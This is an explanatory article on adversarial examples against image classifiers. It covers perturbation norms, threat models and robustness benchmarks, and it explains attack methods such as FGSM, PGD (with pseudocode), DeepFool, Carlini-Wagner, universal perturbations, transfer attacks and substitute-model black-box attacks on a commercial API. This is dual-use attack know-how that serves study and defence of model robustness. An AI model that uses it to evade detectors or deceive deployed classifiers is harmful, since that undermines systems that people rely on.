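# Adversarial examples and the fragility of what neural networks learn

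## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has changed slightly, in a way chosen to make the model get it wrong, while a person would still label it correctly. Most of the research concerns images, and the best-known case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave it to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When they added a faint pattern that looks like coloured static, GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees the same panda in both pictures.

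No number in the image changed by more than 0.007 on GoogLeNet's input scale, which is about one step of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Goodfellow later explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change affected only the 32-bit numbers fed to the network and was too small to alter the 8-bit picture used for publication, which would make the two printed pandas identical. GoogLeNet's top label for the static alone was "nematode", a kind of worm, at 8.2% confidence, so the static is not a hidden drawing of a gibbon.

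### Pixels, scores and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, and the file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. We call the whole list x.

A classifier is a function that takes x and returns one label from a fixed set of classes. A neural network first computes a score for each class, z₁ to z_k, by passing x through many layers of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights, and training sets their values. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

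p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k))

The label is the class with the highest probability, and the "confidence" in the panda case is that probability.

The loss measures how badly the network did on an input whose true label is y. It is usually −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true label. This is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. For the original panda image, the loss was −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. After the change, the network gave "gibbon" a probability of 99.3%, which left at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss was at least 4.96.

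A gradient measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each of a set of numbers changes. Training computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the same routine, backpropagation, to compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient contains one number per pixel value, showing which way to move that value to raise the loss. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) illustrates the procedure with a picture of an airplane. The attacker finds the direction in "picture space" that raises the probability of "cat" and pushes the picture a little that way.

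### From spam filters to image networks

People were fooling classifiers on purpose well before the panda image. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the research to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers could get past a filter. These filters were linear, which means they gave each word a weight and added the weights up. A spammer could misspell the words that counted most heavily against the message, or add words typical of legitimate mail. Starting with the most heavily weighted words kept the changes few and the message readable.

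For a while, nonlinear classifiers seemed to resist adversarial attacks. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and they credited the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers, and say that nobody had yet designed one for nonlinear ones.

In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used the gradient to evade classifiers. Their method changes a malicious file step by step to lower the classifier's "malicious" score, while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original. They tested it on PDF malware detectors that counted keywords in the file. The attacker could only add keywords, since removing them risked corrupting the file. Linear support vector machines, an older type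 of classifier, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks were at first much harder to evade because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files, which left the attack almost no gradient to follow. Adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones made the attack work on neural networks too. They also altered an image of a handwritten "3" so that a linear classifier labelled it a "7". The change was visible, since their limit allowed as much total alteration as turning about twenty of the image's 784 pixels from black to white.

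Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came across the same phenomenon while pursuing a different question, and gave it its name. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting to find changes to the background or to the object's shape. Instead, the changes were almost invisible, and Szegedy and colleagues found one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They got AlexNet, the network that had recently made deep learning dominant in image recognition, to label as "ostrich" a random selection of photographs it had previously labelled correctly.

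"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared adversarial changes with random noise. When handwritten digits were covered with noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, the network still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero, so the direction of a change can matter far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled separately trained networks.

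### Measuring the size of a change

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes added to the image, so that the network receives x + δ. To call δ small, researchers need a way to measure it and a limit, the budget ε. Two measures dominate. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i|

The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_m²)

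An ℓ∞ limit of ε = 8/255 lets every pixel value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all the values can change by the maximum at once. An ℓ2 limit instead applies to the combined change across all pixel values. With ε = 0.5, the attacker could shift a single pixel value by half the range or make much smaller changes across the whole picture.

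Most of the reported results in this field come from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and airplanes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. Researchers compare models on these datasets through a public ranking, *RobustBench* (2020). Its usual budgets are ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 test images, and ℓ∞ 4/255 on ImageNet, with 5,000. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses the same budgets.

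These budgets are not interchangeable. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget for the same images. On ImageNet the limit per value is half as large, but there are 49 times as many values, so the ℓ2 length is about 6.1. The panda's budget was roughly one brightness step, far tighter than either ℓ∞ limit.

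### A small norm is a stand-in for human eyesight

The definition of an adversarial example depends on what a person would see, but few if any attack algorithms consult a person at each step. They use the norm of the perturbation instead. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that this is a poor substitute, because a small norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

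A change need not be small in these norms to go unnoticed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) observes that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes nearly every value in the list, so the change is large in any of these norms, yet hardly anyone will notice it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested the same idea on people with attacks that alter colour or texture. Participants chose between original and altered images, so a score near 0.5 means they had no real preference. When an ordinary pixel attack was allowed to make changes as large as those of the colour and texture attacks, its score fell from 0.497 to 0.332. The texture attack's score fell only from 0.433 to 0.406 and the colour attack's from 0.476 to 0.437, and neither drop was significant.

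A small norm is also not sufficient, because a change with a small norm can still alter what people see in an image. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that if a change within the budget really does turn the image into another class, a model that keeps the old label is wrong, and a defence that trains the model to ignore every change within the budget teaches it that mistake. This may already happen at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that attacks there can produce "invalid data", images that no longer fit their original label, although its human study had only three participants. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack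 a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to the same budget because even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the attacked images.

Researchers have often adopted the norm out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, half of those because earlier papers had. It also tested several replacements, including a standard index of structural similarity and distances inside a neural network, and cautioned against them too.

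There is still a decent argument for keeping norm limits, because they are precise enough to test against, and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a model will withstand that attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that norm limits are "highly limited" as a picture of real threats.

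### Threat models

A budget is one part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker behind a claim that a model is safe. Carlini and colleagues divide these assumptions into goals, knowledge and capabilities. They want researchers to state them for every defence, because otherwise no experiment could show the claim to be false. If researchers claim that a defence works up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, for example, an attack that needs a larger change does not disprove the claim.

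The goal may be any wrong label at all, which makes the attack untargeted, or one particular wrong label, which makes it targeted. The ostriches were targeted. In malware detection only one direction of error interests the attacker, from malicious to harmless. (Some of the security literature uses "targeted" for an attack on particular inputs or users, and Biggio and Roli speak of error-specific and error-generic attacks to avoid the confusion.)

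A white-box attacker sees the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can't, but may be able to submit images and see the labels or probabilities the model returns. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attackers, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box attacker, who has less information.

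The attacker's capabilities define what the attacker may change and by how much. In most image research, the attacker may change any pixel value directly, within a set limit.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly when an attacker can alter each image separately within the budget. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if no permitted change produces a wrong label.

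Random testing is unlikely to find an adversarial perturbation. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Checking every possible perturbation is also infeasible. Even if the attacker keeps to whole brightness steps, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each value, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17^3,072 permitted versions, a number with about 3,780 digits.

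What researchers do in practice is run an attack and count the images that survive it. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, a small study on pictures of clothing, ran a 20-step gradient attack from three random starting points and kept the worst result for each image. When such an attack succeeds, it settles the matter for that image. When it fails, a better attack might still have succeeded. The measured figure is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy: a stronger attack can lower it, and a weak or badly tuned one leaves it too high. (This assumes that the original label still fits every attacked image. Invalid images push the measured figure the other way, since they count as errors when the model may have been right.)

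*RobustBench* exists because faulty tests repeatedly misled researchers into thinking models were more robust than they were. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks. In a large study, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for almost every defence.

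## How does an attacker compute the perturbation?

A white-box attacker with a fixed budget has an optimisation problem to solve. Among all permitted perturbations, the attacker wants the one that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

L is the loss, y is the true label, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10 (about 2.3) guarantees a wrong prediction, because the true label then has a probability below one tenth and some other label must have a higher one.

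Some attacks instead look for the smallest δ that produces a wrong label. The size of this δ measures how far the original image is from the nearest misclassified one. For a large network, nobody can solve either version of the problem exactly in reasonable time, so all the methods below are approximations.

### L-BFGS: the closest image with a chosen label

Szegedy and colleagues used the smallest-change version. They picked a target label t, such as "ostrich", and searched for the smallest δ that made the network output it. A label is awkward to search for directly because it flips all at once, and a gradient can't show how close the flip is. They therefore replaced the requirement with a penalty:

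minimise c·‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

The loss is now computed for the target label, so lowering it moves the image towards "ostrich". The constant c sets how heavily distance from the original image is penalized. If c is large, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label, and if c is small, the image gets the new label but changes more than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem for a series of values of c and keeps the closest image that has the target label.

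For each c, Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. The box constraint keeps every pixel value within its range. This procedure would find the closest image exactly if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A network's loss isn't convex, but the perturbations were still tiny. The average distortion over 64 AlexNet images was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.7 brightness levels per pixel value. The method is slow because each value of c requires a new search.

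### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues found a much cheaper attack by starting from a linear model. Suppose a model decides between "frog" and "truck" with a single score,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n + b

and answers "frog" when s is positive. Adding δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w_nδ_n. If each δ_i can be anything from −ε to ε, the attacker lowers the score most by moving every value the full distance ε against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|), which is εmn if the average size of a weight is m.

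Take a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, and let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. With ε = 8/255, the score falls by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Now replace the chosen signs with coin tosses, so that each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change (the standard deviation) is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The chosen perturbation is about 55 times as effective as random noise of the same size in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, which is 3,072 for the small image. For an ImageNet image, with 150,528 values, the ratio would be 388. To match the attack on the small image, random noise would have to shift each value by about 443 brightness levels, but the whole range is only 255.

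A neural network isn't linear, but any smooth function looks nearly linear from close up. For a small δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_nδ_n

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This is the same problem with g in place of w, and it has the same solution:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

The sign function turns each number in the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0 if the number is zero). Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation. The static on the panda was an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the target label and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it.

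For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full pixel range, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, though the digits were still readable. On all ten digits, the same attack made a linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of the images and a neural network 89.4%. The neural network's lower rate is probably due partly to the approximation, because the gradient at the original image may no longer be accurate once the pixels have changed by a quarter of their range.

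### Projected gradient descent

An obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues had already done this when Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, added a random starting point and established projected gradient descent, or PGD, as the standard attack. (It's called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) For an ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10, a typical version is:

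```
ε = 8/255      # budget
α = 2/255      # step size

δ = random values, each between −ε and ε
δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x

repeat 10 times:
    g = gradient of L(x + δ, y) with respect to the input
    δ = δ + α · sign(g)
    δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)
    δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x

return x + δ
```

The two clipping lines inside the loop perform the projection by moving any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks δ back to length ε whenever it becomes longer. With the settings above, ten steps of 2 levels can move a value by 20 levels. The permitted range is 16 levels wide, so each value can reach either end from any starting point.

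Suppose we run the loop on a picture of a frog that the linear model scores at 0.5, and that no pixel is close enough to black or white for the 0-to-1 limit to matter. The random start changes the score by only about 0.01. The first step moves almost every value 2 levels in the direction that lowers the score, which falls to 0.27. The score is 0.08 after the second step and −0.09 after the third, so the model now classifies the picture as a truck. Later steps lower the score less because more values have reached their limits. For example, suppose a pixel value is 120 in the clean picture and 117 after the random start, and that increasing it lowers the score. It goes through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127, then the next step takes it to 129 and clipping returns it to 128. After eight steps the score is −0.46 and every value is at its limit, so the last two steps change nothing.

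In this example, PGD ends at the same point FGSM reaches in one step, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. Repeated steps help only when the gradient changes direction along the way. Durgule measured this change in two networks trained on PGD-attacked clothing images, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. At the first step of an attack with ε = 0.1, the average similarity was 0.76 for the network trained with ε = 0.1 and only 0.20 for the network trained with ε = 0.2. The two networks had nearly the same robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, at 73.0% and 75.3%, so a steady gradient does not indicate a weak model. Durgule also argues that the loss during an attack is a poor guide to robustness, but bases this on comparing losses at ε = 0.1 with accuracies at ε = 0.2.

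Fooling an undefended network takes very few steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked a standard ImageNet network, ResNet50, with ε = 4/255 and steps of 1/255. For the median image, the attack succeeded after three steps, which changed no pixel value by more than 3/255.

Networks trained to resist attacks take more steps to fool. Mądry and colleagues tested such a network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Testing it only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by at least ten percentage points.

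### Why gradient search works on a loss with many peaks

Following the gradient uphill reliably finds the highest point only if the surface has a single peak. A neural network's loss has many peaks, so PGD could in principle get stuck on a low one and miss a much higher one nearby.

Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points within the budget for each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and their directions from the image were nearly at right angles to one another. The loss dipped between endpoints, which confirmed that they were separate peaks. But the peaks had very similar heights, with no outliers, both for standard networks and for networks trained to resist attacks.

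If most peaks are about equally high, it hardly matters which one the attacker reaches. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher peaks, and they called PGD a "universal" adversary among such methods. They acknowledged that an isolated, much higher peak could exist where gradient methods would rarely find it.

Part of the reason may be that networks behave fairly simply over these short distances. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from an image to an adversarial example and found that the target label's score rose almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attacker also doesn't need to maximize the network's error, since any point that the network mislabels will do.

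In a few cases, researchers can calculate the best perturbation and compare it with the one PGD finds. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), using small linear networks that had to represent many classes in few dimensions. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the calculated optimum, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. This is reassuring about PGD, but linear networks are the easiest possible test for it.

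Similar losses can still lead to different labels, however. If an image is close to the boundary between two labels, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the network's answer. On MNIST, the robust network of Mądry and colleagues scored 93.2% against a 40-step attack from one random start, and 90.4% when the attacker could keep the best of 20 starts. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a larger effect on CIFAR-10. Running PGD for 100 steps without restarts lowered a robust model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, so a point or two of the difference could be chance.

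According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), restarts help most against models trained for robustness, because they let the attack explore more of the input space. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three starts per image also raised PGD's success rate on newer image models built from transformers, the architecture behind language models. The ranking of the models stayed the same, which suggests that a single start may be enough to compare two models, even where it overstates how robust each one is.

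### When the search stalls

PGD can't move if the gradient is zero. This happens when a network is so confident that its probabilities round to exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the true label's score leads every other score by 110. The other labels then have probabilities of around e⁻¹¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁸, which a standard 32-bit number rounds to zero. The computed loss is flat, so its gradient is zero, and because sign(0) is 0, PGD takes no step. Carlini and Wagner found this problem in networks trained with a defence called defensive distillation, which had made the scores roughly a hundred times larger. Older attacks failed on these networks even though adversarial examples still existed. A later section on failed defences covers this problem, which is known as gradient masking.

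PGD can also cycle because its steps have a fixed length. If a single pixel's loss is highest 1 level above its starting value and each step is 2 levels long, the attack jumps from 0 to 2 and back indefinitely. In practice, Doldo and colleagues saw this only at the edge of the budget, when the nearest adversarial example is just outside the permitted region. Some values then stay at their limits while others jump back and forth.

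Without momentum or fresh randomness, each PGD step depends only on the current perturbation δ. If the attack returns to an earlier δ, it will repeat the same steps and never find a wrong label it hasn't already found. Doldo and colleagues therefore store a short fingerprint of every δ and stop at the first repeat. This gives the same result for each image as the full run, with up to 96% less computation. The saving matters because the usual advice for testing robust models is to use 1,000 steps or more. On ImageNet, by their estimate, one such test takes as much computation as 100 passes through the training data. A repeat proves only that this run will fail, and another starting point might still succeed.

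Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, try to improve the steps themselves. They point out that sign(g_i) is g_i divided by its absolute value, so PGD moves a pixel that barely affects the loss as far as one that affects it strongly, and may never converge even on simple convex problems. Some earlier attacks used momentum, stepping along a decaying sum of past gradients instead of only the latest one. Tao and colleagues' attack, AdaMI, also divides each pixel's step by a running average of its past momentum. They prove that AdaMI converges on convex problems, but network losses are not convex, so the proof is at most a hint about how the attack will behave on them.

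Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the run. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the original fixed step as suboptimal and explains that Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore, then refines the result, using momentum to smooth the path. AutoAttack includes two versions of it. In experiments by Doldo and colleagues, however, Auto-PGD often did no better than fixed-step PGD and sometimes did worse. They also report that on ImageNet, plain PGD usually comes within one percentage point of the robust accuracy that the full AutoAttack ensemble measures. Plain PGD is therefore a reasonable first test of a model, provided that its gradients work and it runs for long enough.

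### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

PGD needs a budget in advance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to estimate the smallest ℓ2 change that alters a label, without the slow search of L-BFGS. For a linear score s(x) with two classes, geometry gives the answer. The boundary is the flat surface where s = 0, and the shortest way there is straight towards it:

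δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

In the frog example, with a score of 0.5 and 3,072 weights of size 0.01, this moves every value by about 4.2 brightness levels. The perturbation's ℓ2 length is 0.90, so an attack with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would fail, even though one with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 succeeds easily.

For a network, DeepFool treats the scores as linear around the current image, steps to the boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, it calculates the distance to the boundary with every other label,

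|z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖₂

and heads for the nearest. Here y is the label that the network first gave the image. The steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so a final adjustment lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

DeepFool is greedy and isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. On one CIFAR-10 network, though, its perturbations were slightly smaller on average than those from L-BFGS, and it took 1.1 seconds per image where L-BFGS took more than 50. On two ImageNet networks, its perturbations were 13 and 25 times smaller than FGSM's. That comparison favors DeepFool because it measures ℓ2 length, while FGSM was designed for the ℓ∞ norm. But on some datasets, FGSM also failed to fool the network on some images, however large ε was.

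### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner re-examined each part of the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues and concluded that its loss was a bad choice. The loss is almost flat near a correctly labelled image, where the network is confident, and steep near an adversarial example. In their measurements, the slopes differed by a factor of about 500,000, so a constant c that works near one fails near the other.

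They replaced the loss with a margin between scores:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t , −κ )

Here t is the target label, and the inner maximum is the highest score of any other label. The margin is positive until the target label takes the lead. It uses the scores before softmax, so it avoids both the flat region and the rounding to zero. The constant κ sets how far the target label must lead before the attack stops increasing the lead. At κ = 0 any lead is enough, and larger values produce adversarial examples that the network labels with more confidence.

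Their ℓ2 attack then solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

Keeping pixel values between 0 and 1 needs some care. If an attack clips them after every step, it interferes with optimisers that use momentum, and if it puts the clipping inside the function, a value that has gone too far has a zero gradient and can't find its way back. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value as

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

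and search over w_i, which can be any number. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1, and the search needs no clipping at all.

The full procedure runs the Adam optimiser for up to 10,000 steps and repeats this for 20 values of c to find the smallest one that works. It can also start from several random points. On MNIST with randomly chosen target labels, replacing the usual loss with the margin reduced the average ℓ2 perturbation from 4.35 to 3.47. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.17 to produce the easiest wrong label, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool.

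The ℓ∞ norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it depends only on the largest change. The gradient is zero for a pixel whose change is almost as large, so the search swings between the two. For the ℓ∞ version of their attack, Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold and gradually lower the threshold. They compared this version with one signed step (FGSM) and with repeated signed steps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average ℓ∞ change among successful attacks, on the 0-to-1 scale, with the success rate in brackets.

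| Label the attacker wants | One signed step | Repeated signed steps | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) | 0.004 (100%) |
| A random label | 0.064 (2%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.006 (100%) |
| The least likely label | none (0%) | 0.03 (98%) | 0.01 (100%) |

If the attacker only wants the network to make a mistake, the simplest method works as well as the most elaborate, and a change of one brightness level is enough. The methods differ when the attacker wants a particular label, but even then repeated signed gradient steps succeed almost as often as the Carlini and Wagner attack. They also run about ten times as fast, though they need larger changes.

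### Universal perturbations

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes a network's label on most images. Their algorithm builds it up from small pieces:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of training images.
2. Take the next image and add v. If the label has already changed, move on.
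3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes this image across a boundary, and add it to v.
4. Project v back into the budget.
5. Go through the images repeatedly until v changes the labels of a large enough share of them.

They used 10,000 ImageNet training images and an ℓ∞ limit of 10 brightness levels, two and a half times the limit in RobustBench's ImageNet test. They then added the perturbation to 50,000 other images. Across six networks, it changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, counting those that were already wrong. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, one for every two classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

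The same network has many such perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images, the algorithm produced a different v each time, almost at right angles to the others, though the patterns looked alike. Most of the altered images ended up with one of a few dominant labels, which nobody had chosen as targets. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, so a change in a suitable direction moves many different images into those regions.

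A universal perturbation takes longer to prepare than an ordinary one, but the attacker then only has to add it to an image, without seeing that image in advance or computing a gradient for it.

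## Do adversarial examples work on other models and in the physical world?

The attacks described so far use the target network's gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. Such an attacker can still compute a perturbation on another network and try it on the target. If the target also misclassifies the altered image, the adversarial example has transferred.

To measure transfer, researchers use a source network to create adversarial images and count how many a second network mislabels. The count means little on its own, because the second network may also mislabel some of the clean images, and random noise of the same size may sometimes fool it. For targeted attacks, a stricter measure is the share of images to which the second network assigns the label the attacker chose.

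### From one network to another

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples depend on the particular images a network learned from. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into halves and trained small networks on each. Perturbations just large enough to fool a network trained on one half gave a network trained on the other half an error rate of 5% to 8%, compared with a little over 2% for random noise of the same size. They then scaled up the same perturbations from an average of about 15 brightness levels to about 25. The error rate rose to between 22% and 50%, while the rate for random noise of that size was still less than 3%.

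Attacks that minimize the perturbation, such as L-BFGS and DeepFool, are poor choices for an attacker who relies on transfer. They leave the image only just across the source network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary is rarely in exactly the same place. Raising the constant κ in the Carlini and Wagner attack helps with transfer because it pushes the image well past the boundary.

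*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested transfer on ImageNet, a harder dataset than MNIST. It used five networks (three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, plus VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. Perturbations with a typical size below 2 brightness levels fooled the network they were made on but transferred badly. At about 23 levels, nearly six times RobustBench's ImageNet limit, between 61% and 95% of the untargeted examples fooled another network, depending on the pair. Similar architecture didn't help much, since examples made on VGG-16 fooled the 50-layer ResNet slightly more often than examples made on the two deeper ResNets.

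Targeted attacks were another matter. The second network gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4% of the time, and larger perturbations brought no improvement. Liu and colleagues got around this by attacking several networks at once:

minimise −ln(α₁p₁ + … + α_k p_k) + λ·d(x′, x)

Here p_i is the probability that network i gives the target label, the weights α_i add up to 1, and the last term penalises distance from the original image. They attacked four of the five networks together and tested the resulting images on the fifth. The fifth now gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the images, though the perturbations were also larger, at about 30 levels. Untargeted attacks on the ensemble needed about 17 levels of distortion, less than attacks on a single network, and the held-out network classified no more than 6% of the images correctly.

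*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) gives the usual reasoning that an example which fools every network in a varied group is likely to fool another. It puts transfer rates anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors.

Whether an adversarial example transfers depends as much on how the attacker builds it as on the choice of networks. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with ordinary targeted PGD at ε = 8/255, and 52.1% of the attempts also produced the chosen label on a freshly trained copy of the same architecture. That is far above the 4% on ImageNet, probably because the two networks were so alike and had only ten labels. Nakkiran then added a term to the loss that kept ten other networks predicting the correct label. The attack still worked on its source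 network 98.6% of the time, but transfer fell to 0.8%. Transfer is therefore common but not inevitable, and a later section discusses what this implies about its cause. Liu and colleagues also found, oddly, that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were nearly at right angles to one another even though the boundaries around the correct label lined up well, and any explanation of transfer has to account for this.

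Liu and colleagues also sent their images to the company Clarifai, without knowing its training data, model or list of labels. Clarifai gave labels unrelated to the picture to 57% of the targeted examples made on VGG-16 alone, and labels close to the target to 2%. For examples made on an ensemble of models, the figures were 76% and 18%. For a photograph of rose hips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers themselves judged which labels were close enough, so the percentages are rough.

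### Training a copy of the target

An attacker who can query the target model can train a substitute for it instead of relying on an unrelated network being similar enough. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They trained a network to imitate the target using only the labels it returned, then crafted adversarial examples on that substitute to use against the target.

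The attacker has to choose which images the target should label. A substitute trained on random noise learned nothing useful, probably because noise looks like none of the images the target handles. Papernot and colleagues instead started with a small set of realistic images, had the target label them, and trained a first substitute on those labels. For each image, they then computed how the substitute's output for that label changed with each pixel, and moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 depending on the sign of the change. Adding these altered images doubled the set and extended it in directions where the output was changing fast. They had the target label the new images, trained the substitute again, and repeated the cycle.

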